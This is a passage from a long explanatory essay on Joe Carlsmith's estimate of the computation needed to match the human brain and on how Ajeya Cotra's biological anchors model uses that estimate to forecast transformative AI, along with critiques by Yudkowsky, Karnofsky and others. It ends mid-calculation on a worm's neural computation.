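Carlsmith's main answer concerns M, the smallest number of FLOP/s with which any possible program could do the brain's tasks. He thinks M is more likely than not to be at most 10^15, and less than 10% likely to be above 10^21. His appendix gives a separate median estimate of around 10^15 FLOP/s for a much narrower class of programs. A model in this class must perform tasks as well as the brain, and it must have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. These parts can have further internal structure, and the model can contain other things too, but the units and connections must play roughly the same role in performing tasks as the neurons and synapses do. This last condition excludes a model that has all these parts but performs the tasks with a separate, very efficient program.

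Carlsmith gave a full set of probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a model that matches the human brain, assuming hardware that does no computation for a synapse when no spike is arriving.

| FLOP/s | Probability | Running total | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | 15% | Neurons may fire less often than he assumed, or a spike may need less than 1 FLOP |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | 45% | Simple models may be adequate, at about 1 FLOP per spike |
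| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | 75% | Learning, dendrites and changes in conductance may need up to 100 times more |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | 95% | Synapses may need constant updates, or neurons may be as complicated as large networks |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | 100% | The experts and arguments may be wrong, or FLOPs may suit the brain's mechanisms badly |

The probabilities add up to only 45% at 10^15 FLOP/s. If the probability in each row is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 2 × 10^15, which fits "around 10^15". But this kind of model is then slightly more likely than not to need more than 10^15, which seems to contradict the claim that 10^15 is probably enough.

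It doesn't, because that claim allows any program. Let B be the smallest budget for the neuron-by-neuron model. That model is itself a program that does the brain's tasks, so M can't be larger than B. Therefore:

- P(M ≤ 10^15) is at least P(B ≤ 10^15), which is 45%
- P(M > 10^21) is at most P(B > 10^21), which is 5%

Going from 45% to "more likely than not" requires assuming a modest chance that some less brain-like program works on 10^15 FLOP/s when the neuron-by-neuron model would not. The statement about 10^21 doesn't require this assumption. Carlsmith thought it very plausible that modelling every neuron is overkill, but he hadn't investigated how efficient software could be, so this assumption has less evidence behind it than the rest of the argument.

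Each factor of ten between 10^13 and 10^17 gets about 15% of the probability, so 10^15 is the boundary between two equally likely ranges, not a peak. Carlsmith's expected value is at least 50,000 times the median of 10^15, because the 5% chance of needing more than 10^21 alone contributes at least 5 × 10^19.

His comments on the rows show that some of the budgets are tight. He guessed that short-term changes in synaptic strength need at least a few FLOP per spike, so the model stays under 10^15 FLOP/s only if fewer than about 3 × 10^14 spikes reach synapses each second. A basic integrate-and-fire model of every neuron would use another 5 × 10^14, half the budget, before anything is added for dendrites. For the next row, he wrote that 10^15 to 10^17 covers 100 to 10,000 FLOP per spike. That is true at his lowest spike count, 10^13 a second, but at his highest the same budget covers only 1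 to 100.

Carlsmith cautioned that these probabilities kept shifting as he encountered new evidence, even late in the project. Some of the evidence has since changed. One of his reasons for the higher rows was Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network model of a single neuron. The smaller networks that followed imply a total for the brain of between about 10^17 and 10^19, which supports the fourth row but no longer the fifth.

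### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

Carlsmith initially assumed that people who talked about the brain's FLOP/s shared a clear definition he hadn't come across. He came to doubt this, and in an appendix he sorted the possible meanings into four groups. One of his tests, which came from Paul Christiano, was that a definition applied to a V100 should give the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip actually performs.

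The broadest meaning does not constrain how a program does the tasks, so the answer is M. It allows many kinds of evidence, but studying one brain reveals little about how efficient software can be.

Another approach is to require that the program resemble the brain, but then someone has to decide how closely. Few people would call a program a simulation of a brain if it copied only the brain's division of work between its two hemispheres and did everything inside each hemisphere as efficiently as possible. At the other extreme, nobody thinks a program must track every molecule. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees seemed to put the necessary detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry of cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that this would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Carlsmith suspected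 that the choice of attendees had strongly influenced the poll's result.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs from the algorithm it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. But a system can have several levels of algorithm, so referring to "the brain's own algorithm" does not settle how much computation is needed. Carlsmith's example is the game Donkey Kong running on a 6502 microprocessor. A program could reproduce the chip's transistors, logic gates, adding circuits or only its overall design, and each choice needs a different amount of computation. One simulation of the transistors ran at about 1 kilohertz on a 1-gigahertz computer, so each tick of the simulated chip took about a million ticks of the computer.

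Choosing the lowest level fails Christiano's test, since simulating a V100's transistors takes far more than 10^14 FLOP/s. Choosing the highest level can give too low a figure, because if a V100 is running an inefficient program, a better one could keep the same overall design and use fewer FLOPs than the chip does. Nick Beckstead, a colleague of Carlsmith's, suggested requiring that every state of the program, and every step between states, correspond to one in the brain. Carlsmith thought something like this might work, but worried that the answer would depend on which steps count as basic.

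The third group of definitions counts only programs that some process could find, such as human engineering, machine learning or a search resembling evolution. Of these, Carlsmith preferred the FLOP/s that the first human-built system to match the brain will use, because that figure bears most directly on when such a system might arrive. However, estimating it requires knowing what different research programmes and training methods can achieve, and neuroscientists have no special knowledge of that.

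The last group treats the brain as though it were a manufactured computer. The number of operations the brain performs each second depends on what one counts. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes cross synapses. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins instead of neurons and arrived at 10^21 calculations a second. Counting the FLOPs the brain literally performs doesn't help much, since many of its processes may not correspond to single additions or multiplications.

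Carlsmith found one version of the computer analogy promising. It defines a machine's capacity as the smallest number of FLOP/s that would suffice for the hardest useful task a programmer of unlimited skill could get the machine to do. This correctly gives 10^14 FLOP/s for a V100, but it is unclear what counts as programming a brain. If only speech and reading count, the brain's own ways of learning limit what the programmer can do. If the programmer can adjust synapses directly, the definition needs a rule against rebuilding the brain into a different device.

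A forum commenter on the review objected to using FLOP/s as the measure, arguing that a hamster's brain running a thousand times faster might match a human brain in FLOP/s, but nobody would expect it to do the same things. The commenter preferred to compare how wide and deep a computation is and how many times it repeats.

### How far the combination holds up

Agreement between estimates is useful only if they could have disagreed. Most earlier estimates multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate and an amount of computation per spike, and they range from about 10^12 to 10^17. The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 figure is the same as Carlsmith's:

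10^11 neurons × 10^4 connections × 1 firing per second = 10^15

This repeats the mechanistic method with particular values filled in, so the match adds almost no evidence. Carlsmith himself noted that if this way of counting is wrong, none of these estimates is a good guide.

His four methods also overlap. The estimate from traversed edges reuses the mechanistic method's spike count. The mechanistic and functional methods both draw on Amodei's arguments, and the mechanistic, limit and communication estimates all draw on Christiano's judgements. The limit method is the most independent because it starts from the brain's power supply, but it supports only the statement about 10^21.

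Carlsmith also noted an asymmetry between "enough" and "required" that runs through the whole review. A single working program would prove that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, but proving that the brain's tasks require 10^18 would mean ruling out every program that needs less, including those nobody has thought of. Evidence that neurons are complicated shows at most that copying them would take a lot of computation. This asymmetry may be part of why Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures stronger, since he was asking how much is enough. However, no working program existed when he wrote, so the claim that 10^15 is enough also rested on argument.

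The firing rate is a good test of how much one input matters. Suppose neurons fire ten times as often as Carlsmith assumed, so that the top of his range becomes 10 Hz. As a worst case, suppose this makes every budget in the probability table ten times larger. With the probability again spread evenly within each row:

- P(B ≤ 10^15) falls from 45% to 30%
- P(B > 10^21) rises from 5% to 10%

The true effect would be smaller, because the computation for firing decisions depends mostly on time-steps, not on how often neurons fire. Even so, an error of that size in this one uncertain measurement would make the first headline claim, about 10^15, depend much more on programs that don't resemble the brain. The chance that the tasks require more than 10^21 would still be at most 10%, because M can't exceed B.

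### Readers who redid the estimate

Several people have since posted their own estimates on online forums, with less documentation than the review. One researcher spent a few months on the question, used different sources and reasoning, and also arrived at roughly 10^15. This researcher's more precise estimate would be slightly higher, but below 5 × 10^15. Accounting for slow processes such as changes in gene expression did not alter the figure much. The result gives some support to Carlsmith's estimate, but it isn't a blind replication, because the researcher had carefully compared the two sets of conclusions.

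Another forum writer thought Carlsmith's spike count was too cautious and lowered its upper end from 10^15 to 10^14 spikes a second. The writer called 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). One RTX 4090 gaming graphics card can perform roughly that many. A commenter agreed that 10^14 spikes a second was the better central estimate, but pointed out that only a few synapses are active at any moment. A card rated at 10^14 FLOP/s may therefore be unable to process 10^14 scattered spikes a second, which Carlsmith's figures don't account for.

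The forum post *structural estimates of human computation* gives a much higher figure of 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It uses the heat the brain gives off to estimate 1.7 × 10^24 logical operations per second, then divides by the roughly 200,000 transistor operations a V100 uses for each FLOP.

The starting figure looks too high. If it is a rate per second, then at Landauer's minimum of 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit it would take about 5,000 watts, 250 times what the brain uses. The post's author suggests that newer, higher measurements of brain temperature may explain the excess. But a warmer brain needs more energy to erase each bit, so it could erase fewer of them. Starting from 7 × 10^21 bits a second instead gives:

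7 × 10^21 ÷ 200,000 = 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s

That figure is within Carlsmith's mechanistic range. It assumes that the brain spends all its energy erasing bits at the minimum energy physically possible and needs as many basic steps per FLOP as a V100. The first assumption is almost certainly false, since a single spike uses billions of times that minimum.

### How the figure is quoted

Many readers now know the review through a single number or range, often with its meaning changed. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, told his readers that it "concluded the brain probably uses 10^13 - 10^17 FLOP/S", in a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Joe Carlsmith*. The numbers are right, but Carlsmith gave them as the computing power that is plausibly enough to match the brain's performance, and did not claim that the brain uses FLOPs.

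In a forum discussion of energy costs, one writer took the review to mean that simulating a brain needs a median of 10^15 FLOP/s. That median is for the neuron-by-neuron model, and "simulating a brain" could mean something far more detailed. The writer then assumed 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule and concluded that the simulation would draw 200 kilowatts. A V100 performs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule and would draw about 3 kilowatts, so the choice of hardware changed the answer far more than the misquotation did.

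The review gives no lower bound on the computing power that programs in general would need to match a human brain, although another forum post introduced it as a study of upper and lower bounds on simulating one. Even for the neuron-by-neuron model, Carlsmith left a 15% chance that less than 10^13 FLOP/s would be enough, so nobody can use his figures to show that a computer is too weak to match a brain.

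## From running a brain-sized model to training one: the biological anchors forecast

Nobody knows how to write a program that matches the brain, but training can use computation and data to produce software that people couldn't write directly. Models that take more computation to run also take more to train. This relationship was central to Open Philanthropy's interest in the brain's FLOP/s, and Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model uses it, along with the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, to forecast when transformative AI might be developed.

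In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model" with the methods of 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI. A transformative model is a single trained system that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured it raising economic growth from roughly 3% a year to about 30%. She then asked when a developer could afford the training. When she posted the work online in September 2020, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

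The draft uses six "anchors", each a different way of estimating the training compute from biology. Three of them assume an ordinary neural network of about the brain's size and differ only in the training horizon, which is how much experience one unit of feedback takes. These three hold 65% of her probability, and all use the same formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second.
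- H is the training horizon in subjective seconds.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- K × P^α is the number of units of feedback, or data points, that the model needs.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For reading, that amount is three or four words. If a model runs at a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s and also reads a thousand times as fast, it uses the same number of FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

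### From the brain to the model

Cotra took Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain. She centred F on ten times as much, 10^16, because she expected the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. Part of her evidence was Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and to be 1,000 to 100,000 times as costly to make. Cotra thought that FLOP/s were more like a technology's energy use than its manufacturing cost, so her factor of ten is at the low end of Christiano's range for energy use.

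That factor also has to account for the extra computation that a program produced by training might need, compared with other programs that could match the brain. Carlsmith didn't estimate that extra amount.

The next input is the number of parameters. Each time a typical network runs from input to output, it performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter. Cotra thought a transformative model would need 0.1 to 10 such passes a second to keep up with a person. People speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives the FLOP per parameter each second:

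- Low: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
- High: 100 × 10 = 1,000

A model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second could therefore have anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra chose a ratio of about 30 FLOP per subjective second to each parameter, somewhat above the logarithmic midpoint of 10, because developers would prefer fewer parameters to reduce the data needed. That gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

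This number lies within Carlsmith's range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so it looks plausible if a parameter is equivalent to a synapse. But the two agree partly because Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses to get FLOP/s, and Cotra's ratio largely undoes that multiplication.

### How much data, and how long each piece takes

By 2020 researchers had found that larger networks need more training data, and that the need grows in a fairly regular way. Cotra took the number of data points to rise with P to the power of about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. In one of her examples K is 1,700. With these values, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs:

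1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10^14 data points

That is about two for each parameter. A data point here is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one judged only on a finished novel might need years of subjective experience for one data point.

Cotra divided the possible training horizons into three ranges, each spanning a factor of 1,000:

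| Neural network anchor | Training horizon | Median horizon | Cotra's median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP |

Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the bottom of the long range, but only 12 days is consistent with the ranges having equal widths and the long range having a median of a year.

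For the medium horizon, 8.8 hours is about 32,000 seconds, so the formula gives:

10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^35 FLOP

This is seven times her median. She drew each input, including K and the exponent, from a probability distribution, so her median need not equal the product of the central values. Anyone who redoes the calculation with the values from her example should expect this difference, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the result.

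Her medians also rise by a factor of about 3,000 from one horizon to the next, although each horizon is only 1,000 times as long as the one before. A later summary by the research organisation Epoch AI gives 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one. True medians of 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37 would fit a factor of 1,000 per step and could round to either set of figures, so rounding may explain the disagreement.

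### Seconds or years of feedback

The training horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She found every value from one second to several years plausible.

A short horizon is probably enough for a lot of useful work. Cotra described how developers might automate customer service calls by training a model on internet text, training it further to predict what human agents say, and then adjusting it using customers' ratings. A call lasts only a few minutes, and much of what the model has to learn, such as producing sensible English, can be checked almost word by word. She thought models of this kind could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work or make it much more efficient.

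Transforming the economy might require a model that can learn new skills as efficiently as a person, an ability that short-horizon training doesn't produce. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet the model was much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. Gradient descent had not become dramatically more data-efficient in decades. Cotra therefore expected developers to use gradient descent to find a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations lasting months or years. Developers might also have to give models months or years of experience to tell which of two learns better.

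Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, which might seem to count against the idea. Cotra answered with a calculation for a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, and a price of one dollar per 10^17 FLOP:

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million

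Nobody had a good reason to spend $200 million on that, so the absence of such a model was weak evidence. Her printed formula has 10^11 parameters, but her total is correct only with 3 × 10^9.

Developers also have ways to shorten a long horizon. Supervisors can reward steps they expect to lead to good results later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, let it combine many of them to reach a decision, and then train it to produce that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved at Go in a similar way. Some tasks may also need less long-term skill than they seem to. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. It beat people mainly through fast tactics, which made up for its mediocre strategy.

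Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and Cotra had no reliable way to average them. In one of her models, a share *q* of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2, which changes the required computation by a factor of 150,000. Nobody knew which value was closer to the truth. A later Epoch AI investigation, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, tentatively concluded that the horizon is too hard to measure for this purpose.

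### The lifetime anchor

The simplest anchor treats growing up as a training run. Cotra allowed about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, from birth to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is only ten times the 10^23 FLOP that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft. Taken literally, it means a company could have trained a transformative model in 2020 for about $10 million.

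Cotra's median for this anchor is 10^28, or 10,000 times the lifetime figure. She reached it in two steps, the first of which multiplies the lifetime figure by about 1,000, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a grasp of faces, objects and language that a model would have to acquire during training. Producing a trained brain also seemed to her more like manufacturing than like running a machine, so the larger penalties in Christiano's comparison applied.

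In the second step, Cotra reasoned that if about as much computation as AlphaStar used were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model or at least made a great deal of money trying. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, reducing it less for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28. It also removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor but barely affected the others.

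Even after these adjustments, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. Its most plausible version needs a model that is thousands of times smaller than the brain and learns from feedback every few seconds. She thought such a small size quite unlikely, because it would mean human designs were much more efficient than evolution's.

### The genome and evolution anchors

The human genome contains about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, far fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Evolution searched among these compact genomes rather than among all possible brains, so perhaps developers could do the same. The genome anchor keeps the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but gives the model only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. It assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, because feedback in evolution comes once a generation. Cotra's median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

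Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model. Each parameter would have to account for about 10 million FLOP a second, compared with at most 1,000 in her estimate for ordinary networks. Designing one would require much more knowledge of how to build a mind than current methods need. She found the anchor more believable as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training requires long-horizon feedback.

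The video game example counts against either version. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same size. If a model needs only one data point for each byte of the genome, learning to pick up new games would take:

7.5 × 10^8 × 3,600 × 10^11 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or less than $3 million

That was cheap enough for someone to have succeeded by 2020, and nobody had.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all the nervous systems that ever lived, from the first neurons onwards. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be like a nematode, a tiny worm. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she allowed 10,000 FLOP/s for each animal. With a population of about 10^21 and roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, the total is:

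10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

By this measure, AlphaStar's training run equals less than a second of evolution, and the program should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Cotra used that comparison to argue that engineers can do much better than evolution. Wild populations were also far larger than an efficient search would need, and an animal's survival is a noisy measure of its abilities. She still left the median at 10^41, partly because she had spent the least time on this anchor and might have undercounted.

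### The weights

| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight | How it uses the brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% | Multiplies it by 10^9 seconds |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | Sets the model's FLOP, parameters and data |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | Sets the model's FLOP only |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | Sets the model's FLOP, parameters and data |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | Sets the model's FLOP, parameters and data |
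| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | Only through the FLOP allowed for each synapse |
| More than any anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% | Not at all |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. She considered the long horizon a cautious default and thought there was an 80% chance that it or something needing less computing power would work. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected shortcuts to reduce a horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and thought a reduction to seconds was less likely. Some summaries give different weights, such as Epoch AI's, which has 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one.

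The last row covers the possibility that even evolution's 10^41 FLOP wouldn't be enough. Cotra could see a case for raising its probability to 25%, but not to 50%. For these scenarios, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### From a training run to a year

A developer's budget buys more effective computation each year for three reasons. Cotra projected them separately:

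- Hardware: the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Algorithms: the computation needed to train a given model halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending: the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. This doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's annual output, and then grows with that economy at 3% a year.

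Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress largely on *AI and Efficiency*, a study of image classifiers. It found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less computation to match a leading network of 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because classifying images is a narrow task that many researchers could optimise directly, while nobody had yet trained a transformative model to improve on. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her admission that she had done "very little research" into this trend and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

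A rough calculation for 2050 shows how the pieces fit together. It starts from Cotra's 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, which she considered optimistic, and an American economy of about $21 trillion that grows to $51 trillion:

- FLOP per dollar: 10^17 × 2^(30 ÷ 2.5) = 4 × 10^20
- Spending: 1% of $51 trillion = about $5 × 10^11
- Affordable computation: 4 × 10^20 × 5 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^32 FLOP
- With algorithms that improve at the slower rate: 2 × 10^32 × 2^(30 ÷ 3) = 2 × 10^35 FLOP by the standards of 2020

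The weights on the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors add up to 35%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 50%. The overall median should therefore be near the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP, though the anchors' ranges overlap too much for this to be exact. The calculation gives seven times that amount in 2050, so a developer could afford the medium-horizon run three or four years earlier.

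The full model's median is 2052, according to Epoch AI, and Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The model gives about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

These are probabilities that someone can afford the training run, which Cotra used as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. She thought the model was too optimistic about the near future, when regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle might delay transformative AI even if the computation was affordable. She thought it was too pessimistic about later dates, because by then researchers would probably have found routes that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave the model's results as about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and recalled that her own view in 2020 had been roughly the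 same.

### What an error in the brain figure does to the date

Suppose the brain needs 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^15. In the neural network anchors, F becomes ten times larger. P also becomes ten times larger, because Cotra keeps the ratio between them fixed, and the amount of data rises by 10^0.8. Training compute therefore changes by:

10 × 10^0.8 = 10^1.8, or a factor of about 63

Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude. The lifetime and genome anchors change by only one order of magnitude, since the brain figure doesn't affect how much data they need. The effect on the evolution anchor depends on why the brain figure changed. The anchor rises tenfold if each spike takes more computation than Carlsmith assumed, since the same is presumably true of a worm's synapses, but it stays the same if the human brain has more synapses.

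To convert this into years, one needs the rate at which affordable computation grows. A quantity that doubles every *n* years grows by 0.3 ÷ *n* orders of magnitude a year. If algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the total is:

- While spending is still doubling: 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.39 orders of magnitude a year
- After spending reaches its limit: 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.25 orders of magnitude a year

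Under Cotra's assumptions, spending reaches the limit in the early 2040s. A tenfold error in the brain figure therefore moves a date around 2050 by 1.8 ÷ 0.25, or about seven years, for the neural network anchors, and by four years for the genome anchor. The lifetime anchor's date moves by less than three years, because its training run becomes affordable while spending is still growing quickly. The median of the whole forecast should shift by roughly six years, since the neural network anchors have most of the weight.

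If the true figure were 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a medium-horizon date of 2050 would move to about 2064. At 10^13, the bottom of the range, it would move to about 2038. The date would shift even more if algorithms had already reached their limit. Affordable computation would then grow by only 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, and a tenfold error would move the date by about 14 years.

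The training horizon can have a larger effect than any of this. Replacing the medium horizon with the short one divides the training compute by 1,000, the same reduction as cutting the brain figure 46-fold. Carlsmith's range, from 10^13 to 10^17, spans a factor of 10,000, while Cotra's possible horizons span a factor of a billion.

The figure of 1.8 also depends on the assumption that a higher estimate of the brain's FLOP/s always means more parameters and more training data, which may not be true. If synapses needed 10 FLOP per spike instead of 1, the brain's FLOP/s would rise tenfold, but its number of synapses would not change. A network modelled on it might then need no more parameters or data, and training compute would rise by one order of magnitude instead of 1.8. Around 2050, that would mean a delay of four years. Cotra's formula treats every reason for a higher brain figure alike,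 so it probably overstates the effect of the uncertainties that worried Carlsmith's experts most, such as complicated synapses and dendrites.

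## Forecasters' objections and how the forecast has fared

Most critics of Cotra's forecast had few objections to Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s but objected to how she used it. The forecast could be wrong for reasons unrelated to the brain, so its record doesn't directly test the brain estimate.

### Does biology constrain the date at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, made the broadest objection. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that no biological quantity can show when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, however accurately it is measured. He wrote most of the essay as imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy.

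In Yudkowsky's account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. He thought they could infer almost nothing about what engineers would need from what evolution needed to produce the brain, because engineers use different methods.

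Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows chips and neurons use energy very differently. He expected brains and AI systems to use computation just as differently. He thought comparing their computation seemed reasonable only because people know so little about how either uses it.

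Yudkowsky also pointed to the method's record. In 1988, Moravec had put the brain at 10^13 operations a second and expected strong AI around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed before 2010, but strong AI did not arrive. A later forecaster blamed Moravec for ignoring the computation needed to find the software, and added up the computation in evolution instead. Yudkowsky saw Cotra's forecast as another attempt to fix the method by choosing a different biological quantity.

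None of this depends on whether 10^15 FLOP/s is right. Yudkowsky was confident that a mind could run on less computation than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in an instant must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A processor that performs billions of steps in sequence can do the work of many slow units running in parallel, but those units can't always do the work of the processor. If he is right, Carlsmith's claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough is more plausible.

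### An upper limit or a best guess

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if, for example, AI improved steadily as it used more power and insect-like abilities appeared at roughly insect-like power levels. He thought computation came much closer to meeting such conditions. He also saw more reason to expect engineers to match the brain's computational efficiency than its power efficiency.

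Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the forecast. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful. Suppose a developer could train a transformative model by brute force in 2050. If someone finds a more efficient method before then, transformative AI will arrive earlier than forecast, so the forecast still works as a rough upper limit.

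Cotra had made the same argument in her report, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes. But she also listed reasons for delay, and concluded that the results were best read as "a rough central estimate". Critics can therefore still fault the forecast for its central date, even if that date might also serve as a limit.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of an upper limit and replied that it holds only if the brute-force method works at all, which he doubted. He expected a scaled-up GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, perhaps at about what people would call GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the existing designs, with decades of further work, was a strong contender. The evidence has favoured Karnofsky on this point. In the February 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judged that the trends linking computation to performance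 had mostly held and that no new approach had replaced deep learning.

An upper limit also fails if developers lack something other than computation. A commenter under Karnofsky's reply thought the missing ingredient might be training data. Text for language models happened to be plentiful, but nobody knew what data or practice environments would teach a model to do everything a person can. Another commenter answered that a company spending $10 billion on computation could spend a tenth as much on data, enough to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years. Developers could use that money to get more data of a known kind, but they might still not know what other kind they need.

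#### Thirty years away, as always

Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's median of 2050 was exactly 30 years after her report. He credits Charles Platt with an old joke that people always forecast strong AI to be 30 years away. He suspected that Cotra's adjustable inputs, including her assumed rate of algorithmic progress, had helped produce the 30-year figure.

Karnofsky didn't think past forecasts followed the joke very closely. He added that people who had read Cotra's report reached quite different dates: his own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less. He also thought "a few decades" had been a sensible forecast throughout the past few decades. Someone who expects transformative AI around 2060, as he did, should find Moravec's date of 2010 to 2020 impressive for a prediction made in 1988.

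This answers the objection that every such forecast must be worthless, but not the suspicion about Cotra's inputs. That suspicion came up again in 2026, when there was evidence to compare the inputs with.

Alexander's first assessment, *Biological Anchors* (2022), was subtitled "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". He thought the dispute mattered because Open Philanthropy had $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. In 2026 he recalled finding Cotra's approach "deeply unintuitive" at the time, but said it had held up.

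### Worms, kidneys and solar panels

The evolution anchor drew some of the sharpest criticism. Yudkowsky used a similar figure, about 10^43 operations, as an example of an estimate bound to be too high, since people were sure to learn methods that needed less computation. Karnofsky agreed that 10^43 might be a bad central estimate but still thought it relevant, because people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

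A commenter objected that nobody knows how much detail a simulation of evolution would need. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for that simulation covers only nervous systems, and even that part is uncertain. She assumed 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm with about 7,500 synapses, or 1.3 FLOP per synapse each second. Carlsmith's figures for spikes and for FLOP per spike would instead give between 0.1 and 100 FLOP per synapse each second, which would put the total between about 10^40 and 10^43 FLOP.

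Counting spikes is also a poor way to estimate a worm's computation, since many of its neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage. Running Izhikevich's neuron model for each of the 302 neurons every millisecond would give:

- One worm: 302 × 13 × 1,000 = 4 × 10^6 FLOP/s
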